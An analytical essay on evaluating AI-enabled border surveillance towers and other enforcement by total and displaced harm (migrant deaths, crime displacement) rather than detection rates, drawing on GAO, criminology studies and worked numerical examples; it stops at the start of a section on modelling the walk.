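# Judging AI enforcement systems by where harm ends up, not by how much they detect

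## Detection, deterrence and displaced harm: the basic ideas

Governments use artificial intelligence to find people who are breaking the law or seem likely to. Autonomous surveillance towers along the border between the United States and Mexico use software that finds, classifies and tracks people and vehicles without an operator steering it. Some police forces run software that forecasts where crimes will happen, and some use cameras that compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. Officials mostly judge such systems by what they detect. But people who are being watched can stop what they were doing, or they can do it in another place, at another time or by other means, in which case the harm may move too. A system that catches more people may therefore not reduce harm overall.

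A much older and simpler camera shows why a count of detections can mislead. The University of Surrey, in England, had many thefts in its car parks, so its head of security put a camera on a mast. *Expect diffusion of benefits*, a guide for police analysts from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that thefts and acts of vandalism fell from 138 in the year before to 65 in the year after. Guards working with the camera made six arrests in its first few months, according to *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (Clarke and Weisburd, 1994). Judging the camera by arrests would count those six and miss the drop of 73 incidents. If the thieves had kept coming and guards had arrested thirty of them, the camera would have scored better on arrests even though the car parks would have been less safe.

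### What a detection rate counts

A detection rate is the share of target events (crossings, offences, wanted people walking past) that a system notices. The system counts the events it detects, but calculating the rate also requires the total number of events, including those nobody noticed. For much enforcement, no independent count of that total exists. A burglary victim can call the police, but an unlawful border crossing or a snare in a game reserve has no such victim to report it.

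The US Department of Homeland Security had added agents and technology at the border for a decade, and arrests there had fallen sharply. To find out whether the spending was working, it asked for advice on estimating how many people were crossing. The National Research Council's *Options for Estimating Illegal Entries at the U.S.-Mexico Border* (2013) pointed out that the fall in arrests could not answer the question without a figure for attempts, because fewer arrests might mean that fewer people were trying or that more were getting through. Arrest records don't show who eluded capture or who gave up after one arrest. US border statistics do include "got-aways", people observed entering unlawfully whom agents neither catch nor turn back, and the official formulas rely on that count, but it omits anyone who crosses unseen.

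Wildlife rangers have the same trouble, and Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, worked out how badly it can mislead them. In their model the number of offences that a patrol finds is

detections = *A* × [1 − (1 − *z*)^*E*]

where *A* is the number of offences there to be found, *E* is the patrol effort and *z* is the chance of noticing an offence when a patrol passes close by. Detections go up if rangers work harder, and they go up if poaching gets worse. Managers usually try to separate the two by dividing detections by effort and checking whether the result falls as effort rises. Dobson and colleagues tested that on a simulated park where they knew the truth, because they had set it themselves. In some runs patrols cut poaching by up to 20%, in others they had no effect, and poaching could also drift by up to half for unrelated reasons.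 The usual plot gave at least one wrong verdict under each pattern of patrolling they tried. A plot of the *change* in detections per unit of effort against the *change* in effort did much better, provided the analyst roughly knew how long poachers take to react. That is a useful repair, but the model treats the park as a single block with no geography. A good result on the plot would tell a manager that poachers had responded to the patrols. It wouldn't reveal whether they had stopped or had gone over the hill.

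For ordinary policing the nearest equivalent of a detection rate is the clearance rate, the share of known crimes that police solve by an arrest. Nagin, Solow and Lum (2015), in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police*, argue that it is fundamentally flawed as a measure of police performance, and their reason carries over to cameras. They suppose that a person commits a crime when

*G* − *p* × *q* × *S* − *C* > *K*

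Here *G* is the gain, *p* the chance of capture, *q* the chance of a penalty after capture, *S* the cost of that penalty, *C* all other costs, such as shame or a victim who fights back, and *K* the smallest profit that makes the crime worthwhile. Each target has its own *p*, and offenders leave a target alone when its *p* is above a certain ceiling. If an officer standing outside a jeweller's shop raises its *p* above that ceiling, the robbery doesn't happen and nobody makes an arrest. The remaining crimes occur at targets where the risk of capture is low. The clearance rate therefore reflects the targets that offenders were willing to try and is a poor measure of the protection police gave to the rest. Nagin and colleagues call the officer at the door a sentinel, and one who arrives afterwards and cannot undo the crime an apprehension agent. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement,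 and Justice* presents a model in which the clearance rate improves while both crime and wrongful accusations increase. In a talk announced in the Vera Institute of Justice's *Reinventing American Policing* (2015), Lum and Nagin concluded that police should put crimes averted ahead of arrests when they measure their success at prevention.

### Giving up, moving on, and the reverse

Deterrence means that people give up the prohibited act altogether because of enforcement. Motorcycle theft in Germany is a clear example, partly because the enforcement that reduced it wasn't aimed at theft. In 1980 the authorities began to fine riders without helmets. A thief who hadn't brought a helmet now stood out, and motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 that year to about 50,000 in 1986, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime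 types*. Over the same years, car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts ended lower than they began. Even if would-be motorcycle thieves committed all the additional car thefts, that would be 6 car thefts for every 100 motorcycle thefts that stopped.

Displacement means that people carry on with the act, but in another place, at another time, by another method or against another target, because of enforcement. The criminologist Thomas Reppetto listed its forms in 1976, and Andresen (2010), in *Displacement*, an encyclopedia entry, goes through them. The obvious one is place. After London Underground put cameras into four stations, a study by Burrows found that some thefts and robberies had moved to the 15 other stations in the sector, above all to the seven nearest. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, a review of 55 studies under the same title, reports that case along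 with one of displacement in time: Detroit ordered juveniles to stay at home from ten at night until six in the morning, and the afternoon's share of reported crime went from 13% to 22%. (A share can rise merely because crime at other hours falls. For that to explain the whole change, though, total crime would have had to drop by about 40%.)

Offenders may respond to a security measure by switching methods or targets. When London post offices fitted security screens between clerks and customers, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Failed attempts increased, mostly by robbers who now pointed a gun at the screen, though a few brought sledgehammers. These robbers had switched methods, but the new methods mostly didn't work. Car thieves had more success switching targets. After Britain made steering locks compulsory on new cars at the start of the 1970s, new cars fell from 20.9% of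 all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but thieves turned to older cars without locks and the overall theft rate hardly changed.

The remaining form of displacement on Reppetto's list is a switch of offence. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN) briefing *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) gives the example of pickpockets who take up shoplifting because police are patrolling the crowds. Robert Barr and Ken Pease later added a change of offender, as when police arrest a drug dealer and somebody else takes over the corner. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* objects that this is really replacement, since no individual has changed what he does. The objection is fair as a matter of definition, but the neighbourhood still has a dealer on the corner.

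Different forms of displacement can occur together. In the 1980s, the Dutch researcher Van Gemert observed drug dealers in two Amsterdam streets who responded to police pressure by changing their corners and hours, wearing disguises, and warning one another by radio about undercover officers.

Sometimes the opposite happens, and harm also falls in places that received no extra enforcement. Clarke and Weisburd named this diffusion of benefits, to replace various terms such as "halo effect" and "free bonus". In their clearest example, the operator of 80 double-deck buses in the north of England fitted live cameras to two buses and dummy cameras to three, took one of the camera buses round the local schools, and publicised the first arrests. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The children knew some buses had cameras but didn't know which. In other cases the crime stops being worth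 the effort, and fear of arrest plays no part. On an English housing estate, burglars had been stealing cash from coin-fed gas and electricity meters. Replacing the meters only in homes that had already been burgled seems to have cut burglary across the estate, since burglars could no longer count on finding cash in any given home. Clarke and Weisburd call the first mechanism deterrence and the second discouragement. Their use of "deterrence" is narrower than the one above.

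Deterrence fades if it depends on people overestimating their chance of being caught. Drink-driving in Britain fell steeply when the breathalyser came in, then rose again as drivers learned how seldom police would stop them.

A fall in crime in an unwatched place is also weaker evidence of diffusion than it looks. In one of the Surrey car parks, buildings blocked the camera's view, yet incidents fell as much there as in the others. That fits diffusion, if thieves knew about the camera but not its blind spot. It equally fits a general decline in car crime that year, or a return to normal after a bad year, since a run of thefts was the reason for installing the camera. Studies of the Underground cameras found both diffusion and displacement. Clarke and Weisburd cite a 1979 study, co-written by Burrows, in which thefts and robberies fell at nearby stations as well as at those with cameras. A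 year later Burrows, apparently writing about the same scheme, found displacement to the nearby stations. Both could be true if crime elsewhere on the network was falling faster still. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the deployment, which nobody observes directly.

Studies of policing in cities are encouraging on average. The review *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (2011) found diffusion of benefits somewhat more likely than displacement, and displacement is rarely total. These findings may not carry over to borders or drug routes. According to Andresen, complete displacement would require offenders who need to commit the act whatever the consequences, as a diabetic needs insulin whatever the price; who are willing to move; who weigh risks and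 rewards; and who have alternatives within reach. Someone who has sold their home and possessions and travelled a thousand miles to find work across a border comes much closer to meeting all four conditions than a teenager who steals a motorcycle for fun, who fails the first.

### Counting the harm on every route

The Congressional Research Service's *Border Security* (2014), a briefing for the US Congress, puts the two possibilities next to each other. If enforcement deters people from crossing illegally, it may reduce migrant deaths; if it doesn't, concentrating it at the border may increase them. Simple bookkeeping shows which of the two is happening:

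total harm = the sum over routes of (people on the route × harm per person on that route)

A "route" can be a path across a desert, a time of day, a method of robbery or a type of car, so the same sum covers every form of displacement. Enforcement can change both numbers. Displaced harm is harm that occurs elsewhere, or in another form, because enforcement changed people's behaviour, such as deaths, injuries or crimes on the routes they switched to.

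The border in this example is invented, and its figures were chosen to make the arithmetic easy. In a normal year 1,000 people cross it. 900 walk through a valley where the risk of death is 0.1%, and 100 go over mountains where it is 1%. Expected deaths are 0.9 in the valley and 1.0 in the mountains, or 1.9 in all. Cameras detect 40% of the people in the valley, and nobody watches the mountains. The government then builds a tower that detects 90% of the people in the valley. People hear about the tower, and the next year 400 take the valley, 500 take the mountains and 100 stay at home. Expected deaths are now 0.4 in the valley and 5.0 in the mountains, or 5.4 in all.

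| Invented case | Valley | Mountains | Give up | Detected in the valley | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tower | 900 | 100 | 0 | 360 | 1.9 |
| Tower, many move to the mountains | 400 | 500 | 100 | 360 | 5.4 |
| Tower, still more move | 250 | 650 | 100 | 225 | 6.75 |
| Tower, most give up | 250 | 50 | 700 | 225 | 0.75 |

The number of people detected is 360 both before and after, because 40% of 900 equals 90% of 400. The detection rate in the valley has more than doubled, and deaths have nearly tripled.

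The 900 people who still cross face an average risk of 0.6%. If the split between valley and mountains stayed the same, expected deaths would fall back to 1.9 only when about 317 people were crossing, so the tower would save lives only if more than about 68% of the original 1,000 stayed at home. Each person who moves from the valley to the mountains adds 0.009 expected deaths, and each person who stays at home instead of crossing the valley removes 0.001, so nine people must stay at home to make up for each one who moves.

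That ratio depends only on how much worse the second route is. If the mountains were only twice as deadly as the valley, one person giving up would balance one person moving, and if they were safer, moving would save lives. Criminologists make the same distinction between benign displacement, such as a shift from robbery to petty theft, and malign displacement, where the new crime is worse. The risk on the watched route could also fall, since a tower might help agents reach people in distress. In the invented case, even a tower that made the valley completely safe would leave 5.0 expected deaths in the mountains.

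In both of the last two rows of the table, an operator at the tower's screen would see 225 people detected, down more than a third from the year before. In one case, 700 people have given up and expected deaths are under one. In the other, most of those 700 people are in the mountains and expected deaths are nine times as high. Better tower software would not help the operator tell the two cases apart, because the difference lies outside the tower's range.

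### Where to draw the line

The system boundary is the area, the period and the kinds of harm that an evaluation counts. An outcome evaluation assesses a deployment by the change it causes in total harm within a stated boundary, and the choice of boundary can reverse the verdict. The tower cut expected deaths from 0.9 to 0.4 in the valley, but raised them from 1.9 to 5.4 across the valley and the mountains together. The National Research Council's panel reached the same view of the real border. It concluded that extra enforcement in one sector may only change where migrants cross, without lastingly reducing their number, and that analysts should therefore treat the whole border as one system. But agencies' jurisdictions don't match such systems. The EUCPN briefing notes that crime may move to a place or target outside the district of the police who did the preventing, in which case it is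 recorded in another district's figures.

How long an evaluation runs matters as much as the area it covers. In April 1965 New York raised its subway police from 1,219 officers to more than 3,100 and put the extra officers on trains and platforms from eight in the evening until four in the morning. Robberies fell sharply at night and, unexpectedly, during the day as well. After about eight months, robberies were rising again. An evaluation that stopped in the autumn would have recorded a success both day and night.

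Drawing the boundary as wide as possible doesn't solve the problem either, because the harm can spread too thinly to detect. Andresen gives an example with nine neighbourhoods in a square. The middle one has, say, ten crimes a month, and the other eight have five each. A prevention scheme halves crime in the middle, but the five missing crimes move to five different neighbourhoods around it. The total is still 50, so the scheme has prevented no crime overall. Yet crime in the middle has fallen by half, while each of those five neighbourhoods has gone from five crimes to six, which is well within normal monthly variation. Pease made the same point about types of offence. If some burglars turn to robbery, some to cheque fraud and some to drug dealing, even total displacement would be hidden by the normal variation in crime rates. A study may therefore find no displacement because there was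 none, or because it was too faint to detect where the study looked.

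## How the United States judges its border surveillance towers

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has several hundred surveillance towers along the borders of the United States. CBP is the agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that includes the Border Patrol. An autonomous tower scans the ground with radar and cameras. When it detects movement, its software classifies what is moving, tracks it and alerts the Border Patrol, whose agents decide whether to go out. According to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*, GDIT, which supplied 200 of the towers in Texas, uses a model trained on examples from the terrain where the tower will stand, so that it can tell a cow from a person, and a person with a backpack from one with a rifle. GDIT's newest tower does this classification on site, so it doesn't have to send full-quality video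 to people at screens.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) formed the Integrated Surveillance Towers programme in 2022 from four separate tower systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed it in June 2026. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) gives the number of towers in the field as 803 on one page and 830 on the next. The lower figure fits the plan better, since Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officials said they would add 1,497 towers to reach about 2,300 by March 2034. The new ones will be long-range autonomous towers for coasts and waterways. Not all of the existing towers are autonomous, and CBP is fitting the older ones with new radars and cameras so that they can work without an operator.

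The officials expected about $1 billion for this from the budget law that Congress passed in 2025. In a spending plan dated April 2026, CBP (2026) set aside $1.297 billion, two-thirds of it for fiscal 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal* that in June CBP ordered more than 200 long-range towers from Anduril, the main supplier, for $363 million. The towers are 80 feet tall, and the company says they can track objects more than 5 miles away, or up to 7.5 miles with an operator's help. The Jerusalem Post's *Elbit secures $370 million deal to strengthen US border security* covers the July contracts of Elbit, another supplier, which has until May 2029 to finish the work and did not disclose what it will deliver. Anduril's order works out at no more than about $1.8 million a tower. At that price, $1.297 billion would buy roughly 700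 towers, less than half of the planned expansion, and CBP also has upgrades to pay for.

### Three tests for a tower

CBP's November 2021 requirements for the towers set three key performance parameters: detection, availability and data transmission. GAO reports that the existing towers meet all three and that testing of future towers has not begun.

A tower's detection score depends on whether it notices the people and vehicles within its range. As with the invented tower in the valley, people who go around it don't lower the score.

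Availability is the share of time a tower is working. CBP officials told GAO that it had improved for the older towers since February 2025, thanks to spare parts and better power supplies. But a tower can run all year and send its alerts to a station with no agent free to respond. Data transmission has the same limit as a measure, because a signal can arrive without anyone acting on it. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) opens with José Morales Bernal, who walked through the desert of southern New Mexico in April 2024 within range of three towers. His crossing should have set off alerts and a response. O'Donnell and Guo investigate why the system fails to catch people before they die.

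Even arrests, which are closer to CBP's purpose than detections, may not increase when CBP adds a tower. Washington Technology cites a 2020 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that towers in some locations made it harder for agents to catch people because crossers went out of their way to avoid them. The study predates most of the autonomous towers, and longer-range cameras might shrink the effect, but it is evidence that crossers know where towers are and change their routes. Later research linked such detours to greater physical danger.

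None of this would stop the programme from meeting its targets. CBP will consider it complete when 2,300 towers pass the three tests. As of September 2025, DHS had never approved the programme's baseline, the document that sets its goals for cost, schedule and performance. To simplify approval, CBP officials proposed basing it on the total number of towers and the completion date, and dropping the analysis of whether the agency could afford the towers.

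### What Congress told DHS to measure

In December 2016, Congress required DHS to report every year on how well it secures the border as a whole, using 43 metrics now listed in the U.S. Code under *Border security metrics*. Fourteen cover the land where the towers stand, between official crossing points (ports of entry). Another 15 cover the ports of entry, six cover the sea, and eight cover CBP's aircraft.

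DHS has struggled to report the metrics the law requires. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a review of DHS's most recent report, found that DHS had supplied 40 of the 43 metrics, and that 19 of those departed from the law's definitions in scope or calculation. Some departures are unavoidable. The law calls for a measure of how effective officers' secondary inspections are at finding serious offenders, but officers make these closer checks for many reasons, and DHS can't label each one effective or ineffective. It reported seizures as a share of inspections instead. Other problems were mistakes, such as reporting 5,218 maritime threats in a year that had 2,518. DHS delivered the report in January 2025 with data that ended in fiscal 2022, so the data were more than two years old when Congress received them.

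The 43 metrics do not include migrant deaths, injuries or rescues. They do cover one kind of harm that enforcement can cause, since Congress requires DHS to report "a measurement of how border security operations affect crossing times" at ports of entry. A separate 2020 law, in the next section of the Code, requires a yearly report on unidentified remains found near the Mexican border, including their locations. Neither section requires anyone to compare those locations with the towers' locations.

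The required metrics come closer to covering route shifts. DHS must measure its "situational awareness" in each Border Patrol sector, which by law includes the ability to forecast shifts in illegal crossings. This would measure how well the Border Patrol understands movement rather than the movement itself. DHS has left the metric out of every report so far.

DHS has also never reported how many people enter unlawfully through the ports of entry, for instance with false papers. That number matters for displacement because a port is an obvious alternative for people avoiding a watched desert. DHS would estimate it from sample checks on travellers, but the sample is too small, and officials told GAO that the checks would not run in fiscal 2026.

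### The effectiveness rate

The metric in the law that comes nearest to a verdict on the border is the "unlawful border crossing effectiveness rate":

effectiveness rate = (*A* + *T*) / (*A* + *T* + *G* + *U*)

*A* is the number of apprehensions, or arrests. *T* is the number of turn-backs, people who cross and then promptly return because of enforcement. *G* is the number of got-aways, and *U* is the number of people who entered unnoticed. The first three come from agents and sensors, while *U* has to be estimated with a model.

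CBP's figures leave out *U*. The Washington Times (2026) found in the agency's budget papers that the Border Patrol detected 394,009 crossings of the southern border in fiscal 2025 and caught or turned back 323,555 of them, or 82.1%. Of every 100 detected crossings, about 60 ended in arrest, 22 in a turn-back and 18 in a got-away. If there were also 18 undetected crossings for every 100 detected, the rate would fall to 82/118, or 69%. If there were 50, it would be 55%.

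The omission makes the result look better than it is, and it can also make the rate move in the wrong direction. The table's first row uses the fiscal 2025 shares, but the numbers of unseen people and the later changes are invented.

| Per 100 known crossings at the start | Caught or turned back | Seen but got away | Unseen | Rate on known crossings | Rate with the unseen included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
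| Fiscal 2025, if nobody crossed unseen | 82 | 18 | 0 | 82% | 82% |
| Fiscal 2025, if 50 crossed unseen | 82 | 18 | 50 | 82% | 55% |
| New tower reveals those 50, and agents stop 20 | 102 | 48 | 0 | 68% | 68% |
| No new tower, but 10 of the got-aways switch to an unwatched route | 82 | 8 | 60 | 91% | 55% |

In the third row, a tower helps agents stop 20 more people, but the rate on known crossings drops by 14 points. In the last row, agents stop no additional people, but the rate rises by nine points because ten people found a better place to hide. An official who had only this rate would prefer the displacement in the last row to the additional stops in the third.

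Turn-backs also count as successes even when the person later gets through. A man who sees a patrol, goes back to Mexico and crosses the mountains unseen the next night counts as one success and no failures. If patrols turn him back three times before he gets through, he counts as three successes. The law also requires a rate for each sector, so a sector can improve its score by diverting its most determined crossers to a neighboring sector.

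The rate also depends on what crossers want. It was 86.2% in 2024, when many people gave themselves up to agents in the hope of a quick release, and such surrenders raise the rate with or without towers. Once surrender stopped leading to release, a larger share of those who still came tried to hide. CBP described them as "more evasive" and pointed to arrests at its inland checkpoints, which quadrupled as a share of the total, to nearly 2.5%. Some of this could be displacement, with people switching from surrender to hiding. Some is probably selection, because people who meant to surrender stayed home, leaving a larger share who had always meant to hide, but the rate can't separate the two effects.

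### Estimating the people nobody saw

DHS does have a way to estimate *U*, and it rests on people who try more than once. Its statistical model assumes that someone who wants to evade the Border Patrol will keep trying until he succeeds, apart from those who give up after an arrest. In a simplified form, the reasoning goes like this. Let *p* be the chance of arrest on each attempt, and *d* the share of arrested people who give up. After an arrest, a person tries again with probability 1 − *d* and is then caught again with probability *p*. So the share of arrests that lead to another arrest, *r*, is

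*r* = (1 − *d*) × *p*, and therefore *p* = *r* / (1 − *d*)

Arrest records supply *r*, and a survey of arrested migrants about their intentions helps to supply *d*. The same arrest records are consistent with different numbers of successful entries, depending on *d*. Suppose agents make 1,000 arrests and 30% of them are followed by another arrest of the same person. If 40% of arrested people give up, the chance of arrest is 50%, so there were 2,000 attempts and 1,000 successful entries. If only 25% give up, the chance of arrest is 40%, so there were 2,500 attempts and 1,500 successful entries.

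Much therefore depends on *d*, the term that separates deterrence from displacement. A person who gives up after an arrest and a person who moves to a route where nobody sees him both vanish from the arrest records. Only the survey can distinguish the two, and it relies on people answering truthfully about a crime they may be planning. The Mexican research institute that conducts the survey did not run it in 2021 or 2022. For those years DHS used crossings that agents had seen or had inferred from footprints and other traces, so its official figures had the same gap as the 82.1%. The survey has since resumed.

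GAO has also criticized DHS for never checking whether this model, which DHS built in 2016, still predicts well, although DHS agreed to do so. DHS statisticians told GAO that the migration patterns built into the model no longer match those at the border. An earlier audit noted that the model assumed agents catch every family that crosses. DHS later published how that assumption affects the results, as GAO had recommended.

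CBP is piloting an alternative called the Operational Performance Simulator, whose development began in 2017. The simulator combines data from operations and sensors with assumptions about how migrants and the Border Patrol respond to each other. Each year, CBP asks every Border Patrol station about its equipment, staff and boundaries. After an outside evaluation in 2021, CBP made the simulated crossers move more realistically and gave the simulated stations a more realistic number of agents to make arrests. GAO saw two advantages over the older model. The data are updated each year, and the simulator doesn't need to assume that people keep trying until they get in.

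GAO also concluded that nobody can fully validate its count of undetected entries against observed data, because nobody observed those entries. The older model has the same weakness. DHS's statisticians thought the simulator's estimate of got-aways was too high after comparing it with Border Patrol and Census Bureau data, though they wrote no formal evaluation. GAO suggested tying the simulator to the number of arrests and to population surveys, so that it could not produce more migrants than the surveys allow. That limit would be useful, but it would not catch an estimate that is too low because it misses a new route through the mountains.

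CBP developed a simulator in which migrants respond to enforcement, to see how different resources change the numbers of arrests, got-aways and turn-backs. In principle, it could also show where people might go when a tower goes up. Deaths are not among the simulator results that GAO lists.

### CBP's case for counting detections

CBP has reasonable grounds for judging towers by what they detect. Agents make the arrests, and whether they reach a crosser in time depends on staffing, roads and other calls, none of which the manufacturer controls. Paying the manufacturer based on arrests would therefore penalize it for CBP's own shortages. Detection, availability and data transmission depend on the tower itself, and CBP can test them before it pays.

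Staffing is one reason to want automatic detection. In 2006 the governor of Texas spent $5 million on border cameras and put the footage online for volunteers to watch, but within three years the audience had dwindled. Several GAO reports have found that DHS added cameras and sensors faster than people to monitor them. According to Washington Technology, CBP argued in 2022 that autonomous systems would need fewer staff to watch them. Anduril similarly argues that agents who no longer have to look for crossings can do work that requires a trained officer. Detection is also the first step in a rescue, since agents can't help people unless an agent or a sensor has noticed them.

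CBP's reply to criticism of its got-away rate is an argument about totals, however. "Far fewer people are attempting to cross, and far fewer are getting through," it told The Washington Times. The facts support that. Got-aways fell from more than 250,000 in 2024 to about 70,000 in 2025, even as the effectiveness rate got worse. Working back from the two rates, known crossings fell by more than three-quarters. The average risk per crosser would have had to more than quadruple to cancel out a fall of that size. (The comparison is a little generous, since people who planned to surrender had less reason to take a remote and dangerous route.)

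But that credits the whole of border policy, and the towers are one part of it. In the same period the government stopped releasing people at the border, joint operations with Mexico more than doubled, and soldiers arrived. Defense Daily's *Acting CBP Chief Credits DoD's Expanded Role At Border* reports that CBP's acting head gave the military's people and equipment an important share of the credit. Construction is also under way on a barrier that ABC News' *Trump administration's $46 billion 'smart wall' races ahead on the US-Mexico border* (2026) describes as steel fencing combined with sensors and cameras. The falling total alone doesn't let an evaluator separate the towers' effect from the effects of these other measures.

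The more interesting defence is that displacement should end once coverage is complete, because towers would have made every alternative route impassable. Coverage is still far from complete. Anduril's first 300 towers covered 30% of the southern land border by late 2024, according to Smith, and older towers watch some of the rest. Migrants can also travel by sea. In April 2026 the authorities found a boat carrying 29 migrants near the Channel Islands of California, and CBP plans to put its new long-range towers in coastal and maritime areas. Until coverage is complete, each new tower leaves fewer routes open. Whether the remaining routes are more dangerous depends on geography, which no test of a tower examines.

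### What GAO proposed in 1997

The US government tried much the same strategy in the 1990s, without artificial intelligence. In February 1994 the Attorney General announced a plan to deter illegal entry by concentrating agents, fences and technology where most people crossed. The Border Patrol began with the sectors around San Diego and El Paso and planned to continue with Tucson and south Texas. Congress ordered GAO to evaluate the plan, and GAO's *Illegal Immigration* (1997) covers the first three years.

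The planners predicted in writing that arrests would eventually fall in the sectors under control, that crossers would shift to other sectors, and that more people would try to enter through the ports of entry. They also expected smugglers to charge more and use more sophisticated methods, fewer people to try again after an arrest, and violence at the border to decline. They thought many people would eventually give up as crossing became harder and more expensive. They therefore saw displacement as a step toward deterrence and counted a shift in traffic as a sign that the plan was working.

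GAO found that much of the first stage had happened. The share of arrests made in San Diego and El Paso fell. Arrests and other reports were consistent with people moving to other sectors and to new places within the San Diego, El Paso and Tucson sectors. More false documents turned up at some ports of entry but not at others, and smugglers' fees appeared to have risen. GAO had no evidence for the second stage. It could not tell whether the greater difficulty had discouraged anyone from entering the country, whether violence had fallen, or whether fewer people were trying again.

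GAO called the arrest figures and the other interim results "only a partial picture". The plan rested on three linked outcomes: fewer people would manage to cross, fewer would try, and the number living in the country illegally would fall. GAO argued that the government should draw up a formal evaluation plan, collect consistent data on several indicators for each outcome, and study how the indicators affected one another. It listed possible indicators, and its panel of experts suggested also counting deaths and injuries. GAO acknowledged that such an evaluation might be difficult and expensive, but warned that without one the Attorney General and Congress would have "no way of knowing" whether the billions spent had achieved their purpose. The Justice Department, which then ran the Border Patrol, had no evaluation plan, though its immigration service said it was drawing up a list of indicators.

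Part of that advice eventually became law. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Pushes Stronger Border Security Metrics* describes how administrations of both parties had kept claiming success whether arrests rose or fell, taking a rise as a sign that enforcement was working and a fall as a sign of deterrence. In 2013, the year the National Research Council published its advice on estimating illegal entries, a bill in Congress called for an effectiveness rate for every sector. The law of December 2016 introduced that rate, along with estimates of undetected entries and repeat crossings, the kind of evidence GAO had lacked in 1997.

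The list did not include deaths, although the Congressional Research Service had repeated its warning about them in April 2016, eight months before Congress passed the law.

Once DHS has submitted ten annual reports, the Secretary of Homeland Security may revise any of the metrics after notifying Congress. DHS had submitted seven by May 2026. In the meantime, GAO must advise on other measures that might be suitable. In June 2026, after reviewing 43 of its own recent reports on border security, GAO suggested four. One concerns the Coast Guard's interception of migrants at sea, one concerns the performance of cargo and vehicle scanners, and two concern the effort against fentanyl smuggling.

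## Migrant deaths in the Arizona desert

The planners of the 1994 strategy, called "prevention through deterrence", expected enforcement in the cities to push people elsewhere, and much of the traffic went to southern Arizona. In fiscal 1990 the Border Patrol's Tucson sector, which includes much of the Arizona desert, made 53,061 arrests, 5% of the total on the Mexican border. In 2000 it made 616,346, or 37%. *The contribution of physical exertion to heat-related illness and death* (Chambers, Boyce and colleagues, 2023) quotes the plan, which aimed to move crossers onto land "less suited for crossing and more suited for enforcement" and acknowledged that people in remote stretches could "find themselves in mortal danger". The paper also quotes GAO's 1997 evaluation, which noted that deaths might rise if the strategy succeeded, because people would attempt the mountains and the desert instead.

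Migrant deaths investigated by the medical examiner's office in Tucson rose from 8 in fiscal 1990 to 199 in fiscal 2005. The office has handled about 95% of the migrant remains found in Arizona over two decades. *The Funnel Effect* (2006), by the Binational Migration Institute, a research group at the University of Arizona, blamed US policy for the rise. The funnel effect is the shift of migration routes towards remote and dangerous terrain as governments close or watch the easier routes.

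In August 2006 GAO compared the Border Patrol's records of migrant deaths with federal death certificates and state registries, and found the same upward trend in all three. By the Border Patrol's count, deaths along the whole Mexican border went from 241 in 1999 to 472 in 2005, while published estimates of illegal entries showed no matching rise. In the death certificates, the Tucson sector accounted for more than three-quarters of the increase between 1990 and 2003. The leading cause of death changed from traffic accidents in the early 1990s, when many people crossed busy highways near cities, to heat from the late 1990s. GAO thought this fitted its earlier evidence that migrants had shifted from San Diego and El Paso into the desert.

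The doubling in deaths since 1995 that GAO reported is partly due to its starting year. Deaths had been falling from the late 1980s to the early 1990s, so 1995 was close to a low. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* summarises research by Eschbach and colleagues, which found about as many deaths a year before the 1994 build-up as after it, with a low point around 1994. The change in where and how people died is therefore better evidence for the funnel effect than the doubling.

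### How the dead are counted

Nobody knows how many people have died. The Intercept (2023) reports at least 10,000 deaths along the whole border over two and a half decades, and most researchers think the true figure is considerably higher. *Migrant Deaths in Southern Arizona* (Martínez, Reineke and colleagues, 2021) counts "recovered remains" rather than deaths, because some bodies have never been found and bones found this year may belong to someone who died several years ago. It lists 3,356 recovered remains between 1990 and 2020. A yearly total therefore mixes recent deaths with old ones, which is a problem when the number of crossers changes quickly.

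The Border Patrol uses a narrower definition than the medical examiner. It counts a migrant's death if the person died while entering illegally inside a "target zone", which on the Mexican border consists of 45 counties. Outside the zone, it counts the death only if its agents were directly involved. If a rancher finds a migrant's body there, the medical examiner counts the death but the Border Patrol doesn't.

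Even inside the zone, the Border Patrol's count depends on someone reporting each death to it. GAO found in 2006 that some sectors kept in regular touch with coroners and others did not, so the figures were probably too low in places. According to CU Boulder (2025), Chilton Tippin, a doctoral student there, tried to collect figures for the El Paso region in 2024 and found that many deaths were missing from the official count. Social Science Space's *Migrant Deaths Along the US-Mexico Border* (2025) describes a working group of medical examiners and scholars who are trying to produce an accurate total, but there is too little money for the rural counties where many people die.

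The Border Patrol's count isn't always lower than the medical examiner's. In 1998 the Border Patrol recorded 11 deaths in the Tucson sector and the medical examiner recorded 17. In 2005 the Border Patrol recorded 216 and the medical examiner 199, although the two counts don't cover exactly the same area. The Border Patrol has also improved its methods. After GAO criticised it in 2022, it revised its guidance so that staff would record deaths identified by outside organisations. CBP now explains in its yearly report to Congress why its total may differ from others.

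GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), published in July, reports that the Border Patrol began recording deaths and rescues in a new application in March 2026. The application is part of the tool that agents already use to log tracking and sensor activations, which ought to make it easier to compare where people die with where sensors detect them.

The errors in the counts probably don't cancel out. In *Manufacturing Desolation*, Boyce, Chambers and colleagues (2025) studied a desert corridor where the government restricts public access and penalises humanitarian work. Using a model of how much water a walker loses there, they concluded that the restrictions raise the risk of death and also hide the deaths, since fewer people are around to find the bodies. If enforcement pushes migrants towards such places, the share of deaths that go unrecorded will rise along with the danger,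 and the recorded figures will understate the funnel effect.

### Modelling the walk

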